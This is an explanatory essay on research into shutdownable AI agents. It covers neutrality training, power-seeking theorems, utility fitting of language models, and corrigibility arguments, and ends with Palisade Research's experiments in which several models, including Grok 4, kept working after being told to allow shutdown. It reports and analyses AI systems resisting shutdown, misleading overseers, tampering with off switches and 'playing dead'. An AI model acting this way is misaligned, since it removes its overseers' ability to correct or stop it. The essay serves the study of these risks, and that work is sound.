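A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports similar training for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one good and one bad option at each length. The experimenters then tested the models on 500 new prompts of the same form, drawn from different kinds of task.

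They also gave the models a harder test of another 500 prompts, in which a model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. This trade always raised its expected score but lowered its score for each particular time of shutdown, as in the paperclip example. Neutrality, as a condition on preferences, therefore requires the model never to make this trade. The training prompts had involved no probabilities.

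| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

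The models learned the trained behaviour almost perfectly, and some of it carried over to the harder test. Training didn't just make them more random, because Llama started below 0.5 and fell further. But a neutral agent would never pay, so a model that still pays between a fifth and a third of the time is far from the agent in the proof, unless its users always make it take its most likely option.

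On the control prompts, Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown did not lower the score for any length, and favoured influencing it when doing so improved the score for each length, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant in both cases. It may have learned something closer to avoiding influence on shutdown than to neutrality. Nobody has proved how far such a habit extends, though it sounds safer than neutrality. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where the prompts described influencing a human overseer, training cut the rate of doing so from 91 to 47 percent.

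### Trades that leave the agent worse off

Decision theorists have long objected to incomplete preferences. Suppose the fact-finder is due to discover 3 facts in a short trajectory. Someone offers to swap this for a long trajectory, and since it has no preference between the two, it may accept. They then offer to swap the long trajectory for a short one with 2 facts, and it may accept again. It will now discover 2 facts when it could have discovered 3. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences are complete.

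The agent can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the short trajectory with 3 facts, so it refuses the one with 2. Gustafsson rejects this kind of defense because he thinks a rational choice should depend only on what is still available. He may be right about rationality, but a designer only needs an agent that behaves this way, and the objection doesn't show that training couldn't produce one.

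When the agent refuses the second swap, it reliably keeps a long trajectory over a short one, which POST was supposed to prevent. If an agent's past choices kept filling gaps in its preferences this way, it might end up acting as though its preferences were complete. In 2023, Sami Petersen proposed a formal rule that lets agents with incomplete preferences avoid money pumps, and argued that following it need not fill all the gaps.

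The objection also may not apply after training. Under Neutrality+, the agent's preferences are complete over same-length lotteries, and Thornley thinks the trained agent will face only these. If so, a trader would find no gap to exploit. The gaps matter during training, when they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

Neutral agents do violate Independence, however, and there are money pumps for that as well. In the coin-toss example, the agent would give up a little before the toss to bind itself to resist after heads, but once the coin landed heads it wouldn't give up anything to resist. An agent that noticed this inconsistency might want to rewrite its own preferences. Thornley replies that doing so would probably be difficult and take significant resources, and that the agent would choose the method that used the fewest resources, not the most secret one. He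 adds that the most attractive change would usually be harmless, with the agent shutting itself down after any news except the best. He still calls this a concern, though, and his reply relies on a prediction about the resources each option would take, whereas the rest of the argument is a proof.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

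He describes a gridworld in which the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the agents can reach 1 coin in the short game and 99 in the long one, the neutral agent averages 50 and the ordinary agent gets 99, yet both have a perfect Usefulness score. With two possible lengths, a perfectly useful and neutral agent always averages at least half of the coins it could have collected, but it can still miss out on a large number of them.

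Thornley had already answered the comparison between POST-agents and people who reason badly. The tax evader prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But Thorstad also asks what people lose by building such an agent. *Towards shutdownable agents* accepts that total coins would be a measure closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, and that preference would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

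The gridworld probably misrepresents the design's drawbacks in real use, because an agent choosing between same-length lotteries wouldn't choose at random. It would only refuse to give anything up to stay on. It would also still avoid some things that could stop it working. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car would make a neutral rubbish-collecting robot less useful without shortening its trajectory. The robot would therefore still wait for a gap in the traffic.

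A neutral agent can still be reckless about being switched off. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99 percent likely, and if the agent survives, it earns another $100 whether or not it stole. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to dislike theft for its own sake. He argues that people then get as many attempts as they need to make the agent useful, provided they instil POST correctly the first time.

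That reply is strong if the agent's first bad choice is a small theft, but weaker if the agent can do something irreversible before anyone presses the button, because the prospect of shutdown might have helped restrain it. Whether POST is worth this risk depends on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting such resistance is still weak.

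### An agent that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2025), in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to keep itself running. People get useful work from it by making shutdown depend on the work, for instance by switching it off once it has finished a task. Goldstein and Robinson also think the design would help with monitoring, because an agent that acquired a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of its computer, would tend to use it to switch itself off, which would alert people.

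The main danger is that the agent may alarm people so that they switch it off, which Soares and colleagues identified as a problem when the reward for shutdown is too high. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. An agent that wants only to stop has no reason to do more harm than it takes to get somebody to press the button, and one capable of causing a catastrophe could probably find an easier way to switch itself off.

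This reply is in tension with the way the agent is meant to be useful. If switching itself off is easy, the agent does so at once and no work gets done. If people block every route except the task, misbehaving may become the easiest route left. Suppose the task takes 20 steps and always ends in shutdown, while alarming behaviour has a 90 percent chance of getting the agent switched off after 2 steps and otherwise never does. Shutdown is worth 1, discounted for delay:

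| Discount factor | Doing the task | Alarming people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Here a patient agent is safer, whereas the Third Theorem suggests the opposite for agents that want to keep running. But even a patient agent will misbehave if the task is so difficult that the agent might fail. People could remove the incentive to misbehave by refusing to switch off an agent that does, but then they couldn't use the button when they most need it.

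A shutdown-seeking agent's goal would have to be the event of shutting down, with no interest in what happens afterwards. An agent that wants to stay off has a reason to make sure that nobody can ever turn it on again, for example by disabling the people who might. A neutral agent avoids these problems because it won't give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. Shutdown-seeking has the advantage of needing no unusual preferences, but it fails Thornley's second requirement, that the agent not try to cause the button press, unless people can reliably make the task more attractive to the agent than alarming them into pressing the button.

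## Whether trained systems meet the theorems' conditions

Thornley's neutral agents are designed to violate a condition of his theorems. A system trained without the theorems in mind may violate one by accident, or it may meet them all. This matters because Thornley infers from the theorems that we can't be more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one condition.

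### A ceiling on confidence

Suppose an agent is in a setting that the First Theorem covers, and we know that it prefers its button to stay unpressed. If it meets all six conditions, it will try to prevent a press. If we think there is a 3 percent chance that it violates any given condition, the chance that it violates at least one is at most 6 × 3 = 18 percent, so we can be at most 18 percent confident that it will not try to prevent a press. The limit is about 17 percent (1 − 0.97⁶) if the violations are independent, and only 3 percent if they always occur together, perhaps because one flaw in training causes them all.

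Doubt about whether the agent has the preference raises the limit on our confidence. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, that limit is 48 percent.

The rule sets only an upper limit. If tests show beyond doubt that a model's preferences are cyclic, that limit is 100 percent, which is no help because the model may still disable its shutdown button. It might do so in seven runs out of ten, with no pattern. The First Theorem would not cover this model, because the theorem is about agents that reliably choose one action, but people would still lose control in most runs.

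Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one. But a language model usually picks each word or word fragment at random, from a distribution that gives every possibility at least a tiny chance. Under this assumption, such a model has no strict preferences. Researchers therefore use a looser standard and look for a ranking that predicts most of the model's choices. If they find one, the First Theorem is a guide to what the model will usually do, but it doesn't prove that the model will behave that way.

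### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the largest early attempt to find such a ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open-source and five proprietary language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. They asked each question with the options in both orders.

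To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot's mean is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. If no set of means and variances fits the answers well, the model has no single ranking of this kind.

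The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The probability of a cycle, where a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, also fell with size, to below 1 percent in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points. One starting point might have a 70 percent chance of leading to a good outcome and the other a 20 percent chance. Larger models tended to value the starting points in line with those chances, but not when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. These findings are relevant to Better Chances and Backward Induction, which concern how an agent deals with risk and looks ahead.

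If the trend is real, more capable models are less likely to fall outside the First Theorem's conditions by accident. Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four areas, including government policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model in every area.

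### Gaps that a forced choice hides

The Second and Third Theorems also assume Completeness, the absence of preferential gaps. Forced choices test this poorly, because a model with a gap between two outcomes still has to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for Completeness and found that larger models chose more firmly and more consistently across framings. But a model that splits its answers evenly may either be indifferent between the outcomes or have a preferential gap.

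Thornley distinguishes indifference from a gap by improving one option slightly. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Noise makes this test difficult. Suppose an improvement raises the mean value that an indifferent model assigns to one option by 0.1. If the variances of the two options' values sum to 1, the model will choose the improved option 54 percent of the time instead of 50, which is hard to distinguish from a gap unless the experimenter repeats the choice several hundred times.

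Some studies define completeness differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests models trained to reason at length, counts an answer such as "undecidable" as a violation, so it can detect a gap that a model reports. But a model might say "undecidable" about an ethical question because its training discouraged it from taking sides. The study also counts any choice that changes when the options swap places, but such a change can come from a habit of picking whichever option comes first, which is a different fault from a gap. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model could have gaps everywhere and still get a perfect score.

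So a high score for completeness may tell us little about Thornley's condition.

### Several rankings in one model

Researchers also disagree about what the remaining cycles mean. Mazeika and colleagues' method treats them as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit.

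If a model's choices came from a single ranking plus noise, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time must choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found violations too large to be sampling noise in nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

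That example is a real cycle, but a model can fail this test without having one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which compares judgements about seven moral principles, includes a weaker test. A model passes if the principles can be put in a single ranking where, for every pair, it picks the higher-ranked principle at least half the time. A model that chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and A over C 55 percent passes the weaker test and fails the stronger one. The weaker test is closer to Thornley's Transitivity, so failing only the stronger test doesn't put a model outside the First Theorem's conditions.

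Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of internally consistent rankings, and they found that a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of nearly five for city populations. Because populations have right answers, those multiple rankings seem more likely to reflect gaps in the model's knowledge than conflicting values.

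A mixture wouldn't make a model safe. Suppose that it follows each of these rankings in a third of its conversations:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Suppose a model follows one of three rankings in each conversation, each equally often. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Across conversations, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its average choices form a cycle. But its ranking within any one conversation is transitive. If all three rankings also put staying on above shutting down, and the model meets the other conditions, it will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed every time. Chawla and colleagues say only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings, not that the model contains them. Even so, a cycle in the averages is weak evidence that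 the model will violate Transitivity when it decides whether to resist shutdown.

Pairwise questions can't test Option Set Independence, the condition that an agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. A direct test would add a third option and check whether the model still ranked the first two the same way. The closest evidence in *Utility Engineering* comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. The larger set of options may explain some of the misses, but so may noise or the model's failure to generate its highest-utility option.

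### Patience measured in dollars

How patient models are also matters for the Third Theorem. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000 after ten months, the model values a dollar in ten months at 50 cents today.

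They compared two formulas for how value falls with a delay of n months. Exponential discounting multiplies it by γⁿ, as in the earlier models of patience. Hyperbolic discounting divides it by 1 + kn. The hyperbolic formula closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, whereas the exponential one fitted poorly, and this difference grew with the size of the model. If we choose γ and k so that both formulas halve a dollar's value after ten months, they diverge like this:

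| Delay in months | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 30 | 12.5 cents | 25 cents |
| 60 | 1.6 cents | 14.3 cents |

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic discounter can also be very impatient. One with a discount parameter k of 10 per month would value a dollar five years away at less than a fifth of a cent.

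The Third Theorem, however, requires only very slight patience, and GPT-4o's answers suggest that it would easily meet this requirement, if they reflect what it would do. Mazeika and colleagues left out of their results any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can also change its preference as the payoffs get closer. With the table's k of 0.1, it values $1,200 in three months at $923, so it would take $1,000 now instead. If both payments are two years further away, it values the $1,000 at $294 and the $1,200 at $324, so it would rather wait. Similarly, the agent might refuse to give up much work today to avoid a shutdown soon, yet arrange well in advance to make the same sacrifice later. Designers who hoped to make an agent safe by making it impatient would have to test for these reversals too.

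It's hard to know how much this tells us about an agent at work, because the model doesn't get to spend the money. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the model may be repeating the kind of answer people give about money, regardless of how it would use its own time.

### What stated choices show about action

The same doubt applies to all of these questionnaires. They can show that one ranking predicts a model's answers, but Thornley's theorems are about the preferences that determine what an agent does.

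Zhou and Ackerman tested the connection by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if judges chose its work as the best. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of three other models then compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the prompts.

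The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Other changes to the prompt did make a difference:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
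| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges could detect the difference, but the outcomes the models said they preferred did not appear to motivate them to do so. The last row is a partial exception. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so a described consequence can affect their work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

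This is good evidence against reading motives directly from a questionnaire, but weaker evidence that a model wouldn't act on a preference about shutdown. Writing a better essay is an indirect way to get an outcome, and the model may not believe the sponsor is real. A model deciding whether to run a command that disables its off switch faces a direct choice, which is more like the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

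Mazeika and colleagues measured corrigibility by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asking how much the model liked those futures. Larger models were more averse to reversing their strongest preferences. But the measure records answers rather than actions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. The measure also concerns changes to values, and a model could dislike those without minding being switched off.

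### Which goals training is likely to produce

Other researchers ask what goals the training process would tend to produce. As background, Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that they define a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions.

Suppose an agent in a hall can enter one of three rooms or switch itself off, and each result has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best room is worth 0.75 on average and switching off is worth 0.5, so the hall has more power than the off state. Entering a room is the best choice for three quarters of the possible goals, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal will probably not switch itself off.

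Thorstad's point that an agent may have several goals applies to power too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more general form of instrumental convergence, but argues that its predictions are more likely to hold for agents with a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Many routine decisions about a shutdown button wouldn't offer that chance.

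A more basic problem is that trained agents don't get their goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár tried to account for training. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal, and called these the training-compatible goals. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

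### Swapping two rewards

In the theorem, the trained agent is in a new state from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down for good, and the others let it continue. The places it can reach include a room it can keep returning to.

Let V be the number of visits it can expect to make to this room, with later visits discounted. A visit at the next step counts as 1, one at the step after that as γ, and so on. Suppose the agent has a goal for which shutting down is best. Shutting down must then be worth at least as much as going to the room repeatedly:

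reward for off ≥ V × reward for room.

If V is greater than 1, the off state must have a higher reward than the room. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns what the room used to earn, while returning to the room repeatedly earns at least V times what the off state used to earn. The second amount is larger, so shutting down is no longer the best choice. The original and swapped goals are equally compatible with training, because the agent visited neither place during training.

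For example, suppose the off state is worth 10, the room is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing. The agent can be in the room at every second step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so V is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Shutting down is better because it is worth 10. After the values of the off state and the room are swapped, the room is worth about 53 in total and shutting down is worth 1.

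Patience matters because V has to be greater than 1. If the agent can stay in a room once it gets there, the discount factor it needs depends on how long the journey takes:

| Steps to reach the room after the next one | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything above 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

More rooms therefore qualify for the swap when the agent is more patient. With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. Krakovna and Kramár also checked that no counterpart is counted twice. This holds because the off state has a higher reward than any of these rooms, so each swap puts that high reward in a different place. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or about 91 percent if there are ten rooms.

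To turn this share of goals into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, as are their assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that received a reward of -1 for every step it ran and 0 for shutting down would shut down immediately, however patient it was.

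### Whether training generalises

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it treats training as irrelevant to unfamiliar situations. In his example, an agent finds an unattended albino snake. The assumption implies that the agent's chance of walking away is at most one half, and that it falls with each extra option, such as using the snake to scare children. Thorstad argues that an agent that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that had learned to honour shutdown requests could honour an unfamiliar one, especially if it was urgent and well justified.

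CoinRun supports this objection. If training did not constrain the rewards in new levels at all, running to the end would be only one of a huge number of equally likely behaviors. The agent ran to the end because it had learned something specific from the training levels.

However, it pursued a goal its trainers hadn't intended, while keeping its skill at the game. An agent could carry over the wrong lesson about shutdown in the same way. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but denies that the theorem shows this.

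The theorem's conclusion also doesn't need exact equality. Suppose that each counterpart is only a tenth or a hundredth as likely as the goal that favours shutdown. The smallest possible chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then:

| Likelihood of each counterpart | 1 room | 10 rooms | 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| One tenth | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 9% | 50% |

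The disagreement is about how strongly training favours goals that lead a system to accept shutdown. If training makes the alternatives a million times less likely, the theorem gives almost no reason to worry. If training barely involves shutdown, many alternatives may remain. We can't determine from the proof which case applies to a particular model.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that mistakes like the one in CoinRun become rarer and less extreme as systems grow more capable and see more varied situations. He supports this partly by asking GPT-4o about another game, in which an agent meant to open chests had learned to hoard keys. The model explained why this would be a mistake. He also asked it whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer quickly, it would give people tumours for research, and it refused.

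Those answers show that the model understands what people want, which the simple game-playing agents did not. But the model is only saying what it would choose, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to infer its actions from that, whether the answers are reassuring or alarming. I think Thorstad is right that equal likelihood describes language models poorly, but his examples don't establish how they would treat a shutdown button.

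### When small changes don't matter

Krakovna and Kramár's agent can't reach anything it knew from training. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked what happens if the new situation is only slightly different. They proved two results about whether an agent already known to shut down would still do so. They treat shutdown as reaching a "safe" state that the agent can't leave. Designers can choose which states count as safe, for example by excluding those where the agent has left a program running elsewhere.

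Their first result covers agents that perform close to optimally for a known reward function. Suppose every such agent shuts down within 20 steps on average. If the environment changes by a small enough amount, every agent that is twice as close to optimal will still shut down within 21 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other that has nearly the same rewards and leads to nearly the same places.

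This fails if the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't shutdown. Gunter and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "playing dead". For example, if the off switch now put the agent to sleep, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking at each step, the agent would lie still for about 1,000 steps and then go back to work. By their measure the environment has hardly changed, but the agent never shuts down. The theorem therefore requires every safe state to be clearly different from every unsafe one.

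The second result covers any system with fixed behaviour that changes smoothly with its input, including a language model. In that case, the state is the model's internal representation of the text it has received, and the action is the next piece of text it produces. The result does not require the system to have preferences, so it can apply to a model that is too inconsistent for Thornley's theorems.

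Gunter and colleagues proved a limit on how quickly the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the environment changes. If λ measures how slowly the agent moves toward shutdown, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states),

provided that the change is small enough. For one safe state, this multiplier is 6 when λ is 0.5, 110 when λ is 0.9 and 10,100 when λ is 0.99. An agent that typically works for about 100 steps before shutting down has a λ of roughly 0.99. A change of size 0.0001 would then be enough to make the limit useless. Changes also count for more when there are many states, and a language model has an enormous number. Gunter and colleagues accept that the permitted changes may be too small to be practical.

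"Eventual" shutdown is also a weak standard. An agent that resisted for an hour, did serious damage and then stopped would still count as safe. The first result also assumes we know the reward function, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned the wrong goal.

These results don't contradict Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, because they concern small changes from training and the theorem concerns a complete break with it. Which is more relevant depends on how closely real use resembles the tests. Gunter and colleagues expect that resemblance to become harder to ensure, because more capable models will better distinguish tests from real use and their internal representations of the two will be further apart. People can at least measure that distance directly.

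## Training a model to accept shutdown: the doubt and the measurements

The theorems about small changes start with a system that already shuts down when people want it to, but someone still has to build that system. The most direct method is to reward a model during training for accepting shutdown and penalise it for resisting. Soares and colleagues doubted that this would give people much assurance, as did Thornley. Since 2025, researchers have measured what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work, though these experiments test the doubt less directly than they seem to.

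### Penalties and the search for a way around them

Suppose programmers mistakenly give an agent a utility function, U, that differs from the one they meant it to maximise. If the agent realises this, it can expect them to correct it once they notice, and a corrected agent would score lower on U. It therefore has a reason to make them believe that they wanted U. In Soares and colleagues' example, the programmers respond by adding penalties for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button and building new agents without buttons.

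The argument that this won't work has four steps:

1. The agent still does better by U if the programmers hold the false belief. The penalty makes some ways of misleading them expensive, but it doesn't remove the benefit.
2. The penalty applies only to actions that match the programmers' definition of deception.
3. A capable agent may find a way to mislead people that the definition doesn't cover.
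4. The agent therefore has a reason to look for one.

The third step has precedents in much simpler systems. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which a program evolved designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

They object to the search itself, even if it is likely to fail. They think it is a mistake to program a computer to run a search that would harm the programmer if it succeeded.

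For a trained model, the second step needs adjusting because nobody writes the definition. The model learns it from examples of what its trainers penalised, and may learn something broader or narrower than anything they would have written. The first step is more doubtful. It treats the penalty like a fine on a driver who wants to speed. But training might instead produce a model more like a driver who doesn't want to endanger anyone, and so has no interest in where the speed cameras are. The 2015 argument applies to the first kind of model, and trainers can't use it to tell which kind they have.

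### An aversion that is too narrow or too weak

Thornley describes how trainers might put an agent where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. After enough practice, the agent always lets the person through. It may have learned only not to stand in the way, though the trainers may conclude that it has become averse to interfering with the button. It could still hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, threaten them, or get another agent to block them.

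The trainers could penalise each of these methods too. The agent would then behave well, but this could be because it has a general aversion to manipulating the button or because it has a collection of aversions to specific methods. Thornley takes the second explanation seriously because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button.

A gap in the aversion matters only if the agent finds it, and Thornley thinks the Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will often give up a lot to look for one. That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the proof, since a search may find nothing.

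Some recent evidence suggests that developers fail to anticipate what a persistent model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. The missed failures support the worry about generality, whether or not any of them involved a shutdown control.

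An aversion to every method of tampering could still be too weak, because it has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain. If the agent could gain at most 20 by tampering during training and never tampered, its aversion is worth at least 20, but that might not be enough to stop it if it could later gain 200.

Thornley suggests that overcoming an aversion may be one of the sacrifices that patient agents are willing to make. The Third Theorem doesn't establish how large the aversion is, so it is more of an analogy than a premise here.

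Training may still succeed, but Thornley concludes that a trained aversion can be at most part of the solution, because nobody understands trained systems well enough to rule out an aversion that is too narrow or too weak. Better methods for inspecting models could change that.

### A learner that helps to correct its own mistakes

In 2017, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a roughly correct disposition might be enough. He considered an agent that tries to act on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying in control. When the overseer presses the button, the agent switches off because the overseer wants it off, so it doesn't need a carefully balanced reward.

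To behave this way, the agent only has to predict fairly simple things about people, such as that they don't want to be lied to. Christiano argued that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that would. An agent clever enough to deceive its overseer should therefore be able to predict that the overseer would object. He expected these predictions to improve as agents became more capable.

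He also argued that this kind of agent would help people fix its mistakes. Even if it is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants now, it can still tell that the overseer would like the mistake fixed. It would also want any agents it builds to understand the overseer better than it does. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers need only get close enough and the remaining errors should then shrink. By contrast, an agent that is slightly wrong about people's long-term goals has a reason to resist correction, because correction would turn it away from the goals it has.

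Whether repeated correction removes a model's errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model misjudges 10 of every 100 situations in which its overseer would object, and each round of correction removes half of the errors that people can notice. If people can notice all 10, the number falls to 5 and then 2.5. But if 2 of the 10 are mistakes about what the overseer needs to be told, and these go unnoticed, the number falls to 6, 4 and 3, and never gets below 2.

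A similar difficulty came up in a later online discussion of the argument. People have no way to measure corrigibility, partly because it is hard to tell what motivated an action, so they can't simply train a model until it scores perfectly.

Christiano explicitly set aside the question of how well the model's predictions hold up in situations unlike its training. He granted that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures there, which are the failures Thornley worries about. They could both be right if a trained model helps people fix its ordinary mistakes but has a flaw that appears only when the stakes are unusually high.

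Neither argument is a theorem about trained networks. Christiano's is informal and assumes a model that already predicts and follows its overseer's wishes. Thornley proves theorems about agents with given preferences, but his claims about what training produces are also informal. To settle the matter, a theorem would have to derive how the model behaves around its shutdown button from the training data and the learning algorithm.

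### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran what Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems on a computer, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

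According to Thorstad's account of the 2026 results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

In that version, however, nobody had asked the models to allow the shutdown. They had a job to finish and a notice that something was about to interrupt it. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that they carried on. The more informative results come from versions in which the researchers added an instruction:

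- When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4.
- When the instruction also made clear that compliance came first even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs.
- When the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent.

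The 67 percent figure is the hardest to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because the instruction addressed the exact conflict the model faced. But the fall from 67 to 2 percent is just as hard to explain if Grok 4 had a strong goal independent of its instructions. It seems more likely that the model was balancing two instructions and gave the maths higher priority than its user wanted.

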